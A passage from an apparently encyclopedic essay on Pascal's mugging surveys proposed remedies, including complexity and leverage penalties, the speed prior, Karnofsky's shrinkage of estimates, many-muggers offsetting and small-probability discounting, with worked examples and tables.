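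The reasoner therefore also needs a complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes K bits to specify, the offer is worth about L × 2^−K lives. With K at 332 bits and L at a million, that is about 10^−94 lives, so the reasoner can refuse to pay. To make the offer worth one life, the mugger would have to supply 332 bits of evidence, which is a lot, but a person could receive that much in a lifetime.

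Yudkowsky gives another example of what goes wrong without the complexity penalty. A mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, and the reasoner gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The expected gain is one life for five dollars, which is a good price but not the best available. So the reasoner asks the mugger to save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny instead. The probability is now 500 times higher, so the expected gain is still one life, and the reasoner pays the penny.

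The prior must also penalize complexity for expected utility to converge. Suppose the reasoner considers every N and gives power over N people a probability of 1/N. Each possibility contributes (1/N) × N = 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, also have an infinite sum, so they can't be credences in rival hypotheses. Multiplying each probability by a complexity weight of 2^−K reduces the contribution to 2^−K × (1/N) × N = 2^−K. These weights add up to at most 1, so the total is finite. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this combined prior because the prior shrinks in proportion to the payoff.

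Yudkowsky wondered whether both penalties could describe a single reality. He imagined a multiverse, in the style of the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every computable universe exists. Each universe gets an amount of reality that halves for every extra bit in its program and is divided among the events inside it. Yudkowsky called this quantity "magical reality fluid" to mark his own confusion about it. An event in a universe with 3↑↑↑3 events gets only 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's share. The penalties are therefore consistent with each other, but this picture is no evidence that reality works this way.

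### Payoffs that the count leaves out

Hanson's argument counts people you could have been, but a mugger can threaten other things. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* imagined a mugger who creates a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. If you could not have been a pig, the number of pigs doesn't make your position unusual, but their suffering may still matter. The argument works only if everything that matters in the reasoner's ethics also counts as something it could have been. Another commenter had the mugger promise to tell each victim that they were a victim. You have received no such message, so you would know you weren't one of them.

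Yudkowsky replies to the second case that the penalty applies before you take your experiences into account. In a world where anyone has such power, nearly all minds are among those affected by it, whatever they know about it. His later version in *Pascal's Muggle* also covers the pigs, because it replaces people with causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. In a finite network, very few nodes can each be in a unique position to affect 3↑↑↑3 others, whether those others are humans, pigs or anything else.

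Counting causal nodes also helps when one person receives the whole payoff, as in Bostrom's story, where Pascal himself is to enjoy the extra days. A penalty based on the number of other people affected does nothing there. But a life of 3↑↑↑3 days contains very few days on which a single choice decides all the rest, so a reasoner that could equally well be living through any day of that life should be surprised to find itself on one of those few. This reply depends on the payoff having that many parts. If the mugger threatens a single event that is 3↑↑↑3 times as bad as a death, there are no parts to count. The reasoner must then deny that any event could be so bad, which is a claim about utility, not probability.

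Small benefits cause a different problem, because Hanson's count limits how many people can decide someone's whole fate but not how many can each make a slight difference to the same person. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described a lord who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each run, he offers a few people the chance to pay five dollars to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so influence over a googolplex others isn't especially rare.

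The penalty may not apply to the original mugging either. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger creates his victims in order to kill them, and only if you refuse to pay. If you pay, the victims never exist, and your position is not unusual. A reasoner that expects to pay therefore seems to have no ground for applying the penalty, so it takes the threat seriously and pays. One that expects to refuse applies the penalty and so sees little reason to pay. Each expectation confirms itself, so the penalty doesn't determine which one the reasoner should have.

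Finally, the count fails for infinite populations, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes. If infinitely many people stand in a line, the first person can decide the fate of the first thousand, the second person that of the next thousand, and so on. Each person's fate is then decided by exactly one person, yet everyone decides the fate of a thousand people. Yudkowsky replies that if the trouble arises only with infinity, the fault may lie in the concept of infinity. But an open-minded reasoner can't give an infinite universe a probability of zero just to save the argument.

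### Whether stakes may shape belief

Lowering a probability because the payoff is large looks like wishful thinking, a complaint Yudkowsky himself made in 2007. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Skipping the calculation on the ground that an event that killed so many people must be improbable would have been absurd. The laws of physics also allow small events to have large effects. For example, the first molecule that copied itself eventually led to all life on Earth.

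*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* makes a similar objection about global warming. Billions or trillions of future people may depend on what we do about it now, so the penalty seems to imply that humanity has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to do anything, which is far too pessimistic. The objection is weaker than it looks, because one in a trillion is a prior, and 40 bits of evidence would bring it to even odds. Climate science and the experience of living in this century provide much more than 40 bits.

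The complaint about wishful thinking is harder to answer. Two reasoners could have the same evidence while only one of them cares about simulated strangers. If the penalty depends on utility, they will assign different probabilities to the mugger having a machine, though they differ only in what they value. If it depends on causal position, as Hanson's does, they will agree about the machine, but the penalty won't cover every payoff that matters to them.

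A defender could compare the penalty to Occam's razor. Nobody can prove that simple hypotheses are more probable without already assuming something similar, but we couldn't learn from experience without that assumption. In the same way, a reasoner with unbounded utility can't compare its options unless enormous payoffs are improbable enough. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Solomonoff's bound limits the errors of a complexity prior in every computable world. A reasoner with a leverage penalty has no such guarantee for its beliefs about its own influence, and it would never find out if it really could save a googolplex people.

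### Mowshowitz's critique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about rationality and AI, argued in 2017 that the penalty changes the wrong part of the calculation. He would refuse the mugger at first and pay once the sky opens, but he bases both decisions on what policy to follow. A policy of paying anyone who names a large number encourages people to name large numbers, just as handing wallets to robbers with guns encourages robbers to carry guns. Once the mugger has torn open the sky, he has plainly put in more effort than five dollars is worth, so he can't be lying for the money. Paying him then doesn't encourage ordinary liars to ask for money.

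Part of this holds without any theory of tiny probabilities. A number made up on the spot deserves less trust than one from a calculation you can check. But the argument from incentives relies on harms in the ordinary world, such as losing money to a series of liars. If the threat to 3↑↑↑3 people has a probability of even 10^−1000, its expected harm is vastly greater than all of those harms together. Mowshowitz replies that his policy is linked to the choices of similar agents elsewhere, including the people in the simulations and perhaps their lords. Both sides of the comparison then contain enormous numbers, and nothing guarantees that the side he favours is larger. Also, no one is trying to exploit the physicist with the dark energy equations, so a policy against rewarding liars can't help her.

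### Charging for computing time

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also lowers the probability of hypotheses that involve many people, but it needs no assumption about which of them you might have been. It favours programs that are fast as well as short, and doubling a program's running time roughly halves its weight. A program that simulates N people must take at least N steps, so its weight is at most about 1/N of what its length alone would give it. Its probability times the number of lives therefore can't grow with N.

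The speed prior doesn't protect against every payoff, because a program can describe a huge reward without computing it. Suppose a reasoner cares about the number that appears on a screen. A program can write 10^1000 as a 1 followed by a thousand zeros in about a thousand steps. The speed prior then reduces the probability by a factor of about a thousand, which is negligible compared with the payoff.

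The main objection to penalties of this kind is Yudkowsky's worry that they would favour a painted backdrop over real galaxies. If real galaxies take 10^50 times as many steps to compute as the backdrop, the speed prior favours the backdrop by about 166 bits, though the backdrop may lose some of this advantage if it needs a longer program. No observation can correct this preference if the backdrop looks exactly like real galaxies.

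The problem is much worse in quantum physics. On a conventional computer, the time needed to simulate a quantum system exactly roughly doubles, in general, with each extra two-state particle, which lowers the theory's prior probability by about one bit. A gram of ordinary matter has more than 10^22 atoms, while a century of human senses can supply at most about 10^17 bits of evidence. A rough simulation of the observer's own mind would take far less computation than real physics, so the reasoner would have to prefer that explanation. The speed prior thus prevents any evidence from convincing the reasoner that its ordinary surroundings are real, whereas Hanson's penalty prevents this only for claims of exceptional power.

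### Shrinking large estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed another remedy in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was writing for donors who calculate the expected value of a donation from rough guesses and act on the answer. He compared them to someone who prefers a restaurant with three five-star reviews to one with 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars.

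The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. The imaginary reviews matter less as a beer gets more real ones. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. Suppose the prior for that value is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. An estimate gives the value as X, and its error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule averages the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

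adjusted value = X × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Karnofsky sets τ to 1 and assumes that the mugger's claim is so unreliable that its error is as large as the claim itself (σ = X). The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X for a large claim, so threatening more people makes the threat less important. This happens only if the error grows with the claim, as the table shows.

| Claim, X | Error always 1 | Error √X | Error X |
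|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

This kind of adjustment is good advice for donors. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses it as a proposed solution to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint. Someone who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to pick an overestimate. Pulling unreliable estimates towards the average corrects for this.

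As a reply to the mugger, though, this analysis depends on the bell curve. Under a bell curve, a value 40 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 10^−350, and larger values are practically impossible. Karnofsky notes that the same analysis works with log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. But if the prior and the error have equal spreads on that scale, a claim of X shrinks only to a typical value of √X, so a claim of 100 becomes 10 and a claim of 10^18 becomes a billion. The mugger can again get whatever he wants by raising X, unless the error on the logarithmic scale grows too.

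The results change further with a fat-tailed prior, such as a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, for which the probability of a value above v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/v. If the error is always 1, a claim of 100 shrinks only to about 99.98, where the bell curve would have halved it. If the error equals the claim, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 as the claim grows, instead of falling towards zero as it does with the bell curve. A threat to 3↑↑↑3 people then has about the same weight as a threat to 100. With still fatter tails, for which the probability shrinks like 1/√v, the adjusted value grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the claim, so a large enough threat would persuade the reasoner to pay the mugger.

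The dividing line is again a probability that falls as one over the payoff, the rate Hanson recommends. Karnofsky bases his prior on experience of ordinary actions, which gives little information about values far beyond any on record. A complexity prior has much fatter tails than a Cauchy distribution, because a number such as 3↑↑↑3 has a short description. An ideal reasoner that starts from a complexity prior can therefore use Karnofsky's formula only if it first finds some other reason to thin its tails.

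## The view that equally improbable hypotheses must be counted together

A reasoner that can't give the mugger's story a low enough probability to offset its payoff may still notice that many other stories are just as improbable. Suppose it gives a probability of 10^−30 to the hypothesis that the mugger will save 10^100 people if it pays. It should probably give a similar probability to the hypothesis that he is testing strangers for gullibility and will kill 10^100 people if it pays. Perhaps some other lord of the simulation rewards anyone who refuses. A reasoner that acts on the mugger's version and dismisses the others as too improbable is inconsistent, because expected utility depends only on probabilities and payoffs, not on which hypothesis somebody mentioned.

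According to this argument, a reasoner that counts one hypothesis with a probability of, say, 10^−30 must also count every other hypothesis that is equally improbable. Its proponents usually expect the hypotheses for and against paying to offset each other, leaving the loss of five dollars as the reason not to pay, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee that the hypotheses will offset.

### How many rivals fit at one level

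If n mutually exclusive hypotheses each have a probability of at least ε, their probabilities add up to at least nε. The total can't be more than 1, so

n ≤ 1/ε

At most 10^30 rival hypotheses can each have a probability of 10^−30, and there can be that many only if nothing else has any probability. If the reasoner assigns 99.9999% of its credence to worlds without simulation lords, the remaining millionth can cover at most 10^24 hypotheses of that probability. A complexity prior gives roughly the same limit, because a probability of 10^−30 corresponds to a program of about 100 bits, and there are only about 10^30 strings of that length.

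The bound applies only to rival hypotheses, which cannot be true together. It does not limit claims like "The mugger will kill fewer than n people", which is nearly certain for every n from 1 upwards, because these infinitely many claims can all be true at once. The bound also doesn't limit payoffs or the number of less probable hypotheses. There is room for 10^60 rivals with probability 10^−60, and any of them might have a far larger payoff than everything at 10^−30, so a reasoner that counted every hypothesis at one level of probability and then stopped would be stopping at an arbitrary point.

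### From many gods to many muggers

The argument began as an objection to Pascal's Wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes Denis Diderot's remark of 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie added in 1982 that the one true church might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile had shown in 1966 how easily anyone can invent more gods. For each real number x, there could be a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. There are uncountably many such gods, so most must have a probability of zero, but any with a higher probability are rivals to Pascal's.

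Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others. Jeff Jordan suggested dismissing outlandish gods that no tradition supports. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, because perfection implies the other attributes that believers ascribe to God. Schlesinger proposed choosing the most probable bet when several all have infinite expected utility, so probability only breaks ties in the wager. The mugger's payoffs are finite, so any difference in probability affects the expected utility directly, and the defenders' reply therefore helps the mugger even more than it helps Pascal.

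Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, turn the objection into a "many muggers" defence. They continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who won't name a credence until he hears the offer. He says that if the mugger promises x days of bliss, his chance of receiving them is 1/(1,000,000(x + 1,000)), so the expected value of any promise is less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the probability of the mugger promising x days is 1/2^x.

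The mugger responds by introducing hisBoss, who says that 2^x other muggers are silently making the same promise. The 2^x cancels Pascal's 1/2^x, so each possible promise now contributes almost a millionth of a day once x is large, and the sum is infinite. Dividing the sum by 1,000 quadrillion, to allow for how crazy this sounds, doesn't make it finite. Pascal can make the sum finite by choosing a function that falls faster than 1/2^x, but he admits that he has no other reason to choose it.

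A stranger then offers a different answer. One of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused to pay, and Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once someone has included it in their calculation. The mugger's trick is to make the remote rewards for paying salient while leaving out the remote rewards for refusing. Pascal may set aside a newly salient possibility if he finds one he had overlooked that has the same probability and value but favors the opposite choice.

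This defence doesn't allow Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Hiller and Hasan would still count the slight risk that one car journey makes the climate worse, because the journey is more likely to do harm than good. They also consider a mugger who might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each a quadrillionth of a second apart. He is very unlikely to be knocked out at any particular instant, but he should step back because that lowers the probability for every instant.

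### The naming game

Two people could keep inventing opposed hypotheses forever, which Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, calls the naming game. He is criticising people who defend a claim about an astronomically valuable future by saying that even a 1% chance of it would make the expected stakes enormous. He asks them to consider a "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. The right response is to argue that this future is implausible, rather than to name an equally improbable one full of Christmas cheer, and Thorstad would give the carols a probability below 10^−100. Naming rival hypotheses therefore can't replace estimating how probable each one is.

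Thorstad also argues that a strong claim about the far future has a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who thinks it deserves more must argue for it. His reason is that there are countless rival claims, no two of which can be true together, so most must have a very low probability "as a matter of mathematical necessity". By the counting bound, if there are 10^50 rival claims, at most 10^30 of them can have a probability of 10^−30 or more. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than the future he had in mind.

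As Chappell's reply indicates, the counting bound shows that most of the rivals are improbable but not which ones. A claim with a short program can be far more probable than average. The burden of proof is also a rule for debates between people, and an ideal reasoner doesn't need such a default because its prior already assigns every claim a probability.

Thorstad's warning has more force when the payoffs are large but not absurdly so. If a case depends on a dozen independent claims, and its defender assigns each a 1% chance without arguing for it, the joint probability is 10^−24. Multiplying by that probability removes 24 zeros from a payoff that may have had only 50. The warning has almost no force against a payoff of 3↑↑↑3.

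### Why rough offsetting fails

The many-muggers defence works only if the cancellation is exact, as Yudkowsky warned in *Pascal's Mugging*. Suppose the hypothesis that paying saves 10^100 lives has a probability of 1.001 × 10^−30, and the hypothesis that paying causes 10^100 deaths has a probability of 1.000 × 10^−30. The difference is 10^−33, so paying still saves 10^67 lives in expectation. The table shows how closely the two probabilities would have to match.

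| Difference between the two probabilities | Net lives in expectation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10^69 |
| 0.1% | 10^67 |
| One part in a trillion | 10^58 |
| One part in 10^70 | 1 |

To bring the balance down to a single life, the probabilities must agree to about seventy digits.

Adding more hypotheses makes this worse. Suppose the level holds 10^24 rivals, each with 10^100 lives at stake, and a coin toss decides whether each one favours paying or refusing. Each contributes 10^70 expected lives to one side. When n random gains and losses of equal size are added, the typical remainder is about √n times the size of one of them, or 10^12 × 10^70 = 10^82 lives here. Nearly everything cancels, but the remainder is still a trillion times larger than the contribution of the mugger's own story.

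A complexity prior is very unlikely to produce a perfect match. Solomonoff's version adds up the weights of all the programs that make the same predictions, so each program on one side would need a counterpart of the same length on the other. If the shortest program for the mugger's story has a weight of 10^−30, a single unmatched program 200 bits longer would create a difference of about six billion expected lives.

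### Whether the evidence is symmetrical

Hypotheses in favor of paying and refusing can match exactly if swapping "pay" and "refuse" in any hypothesis always produces another with the same probability. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering outside our simulation. Nobody avoids typing it, because nothing suggests that doing so is more likely to do harm than good.

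Paying and refusing are not symmetrical, because the stranger asked for payment. Another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even if a reasoner began with a perfectly symmetrical prior, the 10^67 lives would no longer cancel out after any observation that was 0.1% more probable under one hypothesis than the other.

Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that some of the remote possibilities may be objectively likelier than others. He says only that Pascal, from his own perspective, has no reason to give one side a higher total. This is sensible advice for a person, who can't compare the totals. But not knowing which total is larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and an ideal reasoner can calculate everything that follows from its prior.

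Infinity causes a further problem. Hiller and Hasan allow Pascal to match one endless series of possibilities one to one with another. Suppose each side has infinitely many hypotheses, each contributing one life. If Pascal pairs the first hypothesis for paying with the first against it, the second with the second, and so on, none is left over. But he could also pair the second hypothesis for paying with the first against it, the third with the second, and so on. The first hypothesis for paying then has no partner, and paying comes out one life ahead. Since the hypotheses are the same in both cases, the matching can't show that the two sides are equal.

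### Giving a range instead of a number

Perhaps a reasoner with so little evidence shouldn't have an exact credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a response to Pascal's Wager that says anyone who assigns God's existence any probability, even one half, would be pretending to have evidence they lack, and that the wager can't work without a probability.

A less drastic version replaces the number with a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Suppose the difference between the two probabilities could be anything from −10^−33 to +10^−33. Paying the mugger might then be worth anything from a loss of 10^67 lives to a gain of 10^67. If a reasoner may do whatever some number in the range supports, it may either pay or refuse. The cost of paying, whether five dollars or five billion, is too small to settle the matter, so the reasoner no longer has a reason to refuse.

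An ideal reasoner with one fixed prior doesn't need a range of credences. But a different computer might make the programs on one side a few bits longer, which could reverse the verdict. Someone who thinks several computers are equally good will therefore have several priors, some of which may favour paying while others favour refusing. This is a good reason to have imprecise credences, but it doesn't help them decide whether to pay.

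### Whether the offer is evidence against the mugger

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger insists that his word must count at least slightly in his favour. Hiller and Hasan disagree, because someone with unlimited powers would have little reason to ask for a wallet. Suppose one ordinary stranger in a million would make the mugger's offer, but only one superpowered being in a billion would. An ordinary stranger is then a thousand times more likely to make the offer than a superpowered being is, so hearing it lowers the odds that the mugger has powers by a factor of 1,000.

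This is plausible, though nobody knows what such beings would want. But it doesn't solve the problem, because lowering a probability from 10^−30 to 10^−33 makes little difference when 10^100 lives are at stake. The choice also depends on whether the reward is more likely if Pascal pays than if he refuses. The offer could make the reward much less likely in both cases and still leave it more likely in one than in the other. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original version noted that there is no obvious motive for torturing people only if you *do* hand over the money.

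Perhaps the difference favours refusing, since a powerful being that poses as a mugger might be looking for gullible people to punish. The reasoner would then keep its five dollars, but for a bad reason, because it would be acting on a minute chance of catastrophe. It would refuse even if paying would save a city from burning.

### A mugger without magic

The case is harder when the mugger's story breaks no laws of nature. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub warns a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and could finish one in time if it weren't £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint.

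Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of 10^−15. If humanity survives, a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives. The pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance of humanity dying out later anyway, so the mugger divides by a hundred. That leaves a tenth of a life, which is 2,000 days if a life is 20,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

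Pascal could also have imagined the £2 doing harm, for example by keeping open a laboratory from which a deadly virus later escapes. But if he thought this half as probable as the vaccine story, with as many lives at stake, the £2 would still save an expected twentieth of a life, or 1,000 days.

Balfour's mugger then warns that Pascal will face the same problem for the rest of his life, even if he never meets another mugger. Suppose he is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes a diplomatic building. He might crash into an envoy who was about to broker a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. Pascal replies that the shop on that road has calming blue packaging, while the other shop's is bright orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, some future leader may shop there and avoid a rash decision. The mugger answers that having a story for each shop doesn't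 make the two risks equal.

Pascal could ignore the extinction risks of choosing either shop only if they were extraordinarily close to equal, closer than any human being could know them to be. Suppose one shop would save him ten minutes, about one three-millionth of a 20,000-day life. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 3.5 × 10^−23 in the risk of extinction outweighs those ten minutes. Even if later extinction reduces the stakes to a hundredth of that, a difference of 3.5 × 10^−21 is enough.

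Hiller and Hasan say their defence answers Balfour only where the remote risks are symmetrical. They think at least some are, and reject his conclusion. Yet they count the climate risk of a single drive because the drive makes harm slightly more likely than benefit. If the envoy's road is even slightly more dangerous for humanity, they should count that risk too.

An ideal reasoner could work out which road was safer and take it. Choosing a supermarket for the sake of 10^16 future lives is strange, but less troubling than paying the original mugger, because envoys, treaties and car crashes all exist, so there is evidence about how often they occur together, and nobody chose the payoff to win the argument.

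### A reasoner that already counts everything

An ideal reasoner's prior covers every computable world before the mugger speaks, so its calculation already includes the hypotheses that a companion will reward refusal and that the offer is a test for gullible people. Telling it to count equally improbable hypotheses together therefore doesn't change what it does. The instruction is useful to a limited mind, which may consider only the hypotheses a speaker mentions.

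However, counting every hypothesis weakens the case for paying this mugger, because the five dollars has other uses. Suppose paying him would raise the chance of saving 10^100 lives by 10^−30, while spending the money on physics research would raise it by 10^−29. The research would then be ten times better. A reasoner with unbounded utility would have to compare the mugger's offer with every other route to an enormous payoff, and his is unlikely to be the best. It would probably refuse him and spend the five dollars, along with everything else it owned, on some other tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Even this assumes that it can rank its options by expected utility, which it can't do if de Blanc's theorem applies to it.

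## The view that very small probabilities may be ignored

A reasoner with unbounded utility can turn the mugger away and still spend everything it owns on a better long shot. One way to prevent this is small-probability discounting, which leaves the reasoner's beliefs alone but changes its decision rule to ignore outcomes below some threshold of probability, however much is at stake. The reasoner can give the mugger's story a credence of 10^−30, ignore it when deciding whether to hand over the five dollars, and start to count it if the sky tears open and the credence rises above the threshold. This avoids the main fault of a prior of zero, which is that no evidence can raise it.

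### Three centuries of thresholds

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game. Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the player wins no more than $4 in three games out of four. The game's infinite expected value comes from much larger payoffs that almost no player will ever win.

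Later writers looked for a risk that sensible people already ignore. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. In 1943 Émile Borel proposed one in a million for ordinary human affairs, and much smaller figures for events on the scale of the Earth or the cosmos.

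The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014. He argued that no standard of practical reasoning can require infinite precision, so a rational agent is permitted, but not required, to ignore outcomes below some probability. His main example was the Pasadena game, whose expected utility changes with the order in which its terms are added. Ignoring the improbable outcomes leaves finitely many terms, which have the same sum in any order. But Smith allows that the threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. If so, it doesn't apply to a choice between a sure gain and one long shot.

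Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) makes the stronger claim that we *should* treat very small probabilities as zero. Otherwise, Monton argues, in some situations we will needlessly and very probably end up "poor and on death's door". His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row, and he thinks each person may choose their own within reason. With this threshold, Monton would dismiss Bostrom's mugger, to whom Pascal gave a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, but not Balfour's mugger in the pub, whose story had a 1 in a quadrillion chance. Kosonen remarks that a personal threshold is easier to accept for someone's own gambles than for questions about which outcomes are better for everyone.

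### Gambles that will never pay off

Kaj Sotala's online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive the threshold from the length of a life. Expected value is a good guide to ordinary gambles because the average result of many gambles tends to approach it. If you take a 10% chance of a dollar often enough, you will make about ten cents per gamble. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and you think the probability that they will do it is 10^−21. If you accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, you would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that none of them would be fulfilled is 0.999999999998. Sotala suggests ignoring an outcome if you would expect it to happen less than once in all the similar gambles of your lifetime.

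He admits that "less than once" is probably too strict, because it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. A commenter replied that choosing a lower number removes the problem only by definition. The same commenter pointed out that a disaster expected every 79.99 years would dominate an 80-year life, while one expected every 80.01 years would be ignored. Another commenter invented a lottery for people who follow the rule. Ten thousand people take a ticket, one of them must pay $20,000, and the others receive $1 each, so the organiser makes $10,001.

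Kosonen describes a case in which maximizing expected utility has a much worse long-run result. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin every fifty years for a billion years. Heads brings bliss to an enormous number of planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torture. The chance that heads will ever come up is one in a googolplex, but Satan makes the prize large enough that Pascal accepts every time. The almost certain result is a billion years of torture. So long-run success can't be a reason to maximize expected utility in every case.

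Sotala's argument does not affect another defence of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, none of which involves repetition, will act as if maximizing expected utility. Zhao even uses long series to defend expected value, arguing in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to maximize expected value every time if they considered a whole series of choices together. This is convincing for gambles that pay off now and then, but much less so for one with a 10^−21 probability of paying off.

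### Deleting outcomes and trimming tails

The simplest version of discounting has three steps:

1. Delete every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
2. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Beckstead and Thomas think this version is hopeless and propose a better one, which they call tail discounting:

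1. List the outcomes of an act from worst to best.
2. Remove an amount of probability equal to the threshold from each end of the list, splitting an outcome if necessary.
3. Rescale what is left and calculate its expected utility. Use the removed parts only to break ties.

A lottery shows the difference. For $100 you can buy one of a million tickets, and ticket number *n* pays *n* dollars. Each prize has a probability of one in a million, which is below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so under the first version the reasoner deletes every prize and has nothing left to rescale. Yet the ticket has a 99.99% chance of paying more than it costs, and it pays $500,000.50 on average. If the reasoner instead describes the same lottery in bands of a thousand dollars, each band has a probability of 1 in 1,000, nothing falls below the threshold, and the reasoner buys the ticket.

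Kosonen considers a repair that counts results as one outcome if the reasoner values them equally. This would work if the prizes were a million equally good bicycles in different colours. It doesn't work for the dollar lottery, because each extra dollar is an improvement. The reasoner could lower its threshold until some outcomes were above it, but this fails if the payoff can be any real number between 0 and 1, since each exact payoff may then have a probability of zero.

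Tail discounting avoids this problem. It removes ten tickets from each end, the ones that pay $1 to $10 and the ones that pay $999,991 to $1,000,000. The other 999,980 tickets still pay $500,000.50 on average. If the best ticket paid 10^100 dollars instead of a million, this average would not change, although the expected value would rise to about 10^94 dollars. Tail discounting also gives the St Petersburg game a modest value, about $13 at Buffon's threshold and $51 at Monton's.

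The first version has a second fault. It breaks a principle called statewise dominance, which holds that an act is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some possible case. A one-in-a-million chance of a fortune comes out exactly equal to nothing. Letting the deleted outcomes break ties solves that case, but Kosonen gives another that it doesn't solve, with a threshold of 3%:

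| | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option A offers a 1% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing. Option B offers a 2% chance of $100, a 49% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing. B is never worse than A and is sometimes better. The first version ignores the $100 prize in both options because its probability is so small. After rescaling the remaining probabilities, A is worth about $5.05 and B is worth $5, so the reasoner picks A. Under tail discounting, the two options tie at about $5.11, and the tie-breaker correctly selects B. In single choices, tail discounting respects both statewise and stochastic dominance.

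### Cycles, and long shots that get through

Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or produces cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this problem.

Tail discounting assigns each act a single value, so the preferences it produces can't form a circle, but it still gives fanatical verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and eleven of the million tickets pay 10^100 dollars each while the rest pay nothing. The procedure removes ten of the winning tickets, but the eleventh contributes about 10^94 dollars of expected value. Beckstead and Thomas point out more generally that, with this threshold and unbounded value, an 11-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff can outweigh any sure payoff. The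 rule also has the abrupt threshold that Wilkinson objects to, so creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

The circle appears if the reasoner ignores improbable *states* of the world instead of outcomes. To compare two options, it groups together all the states in which each option's payoff stays the same, and ignores any group below the threshold. Kosonen's example uses a threshold of 2% and a random number from 1 to 100:

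| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

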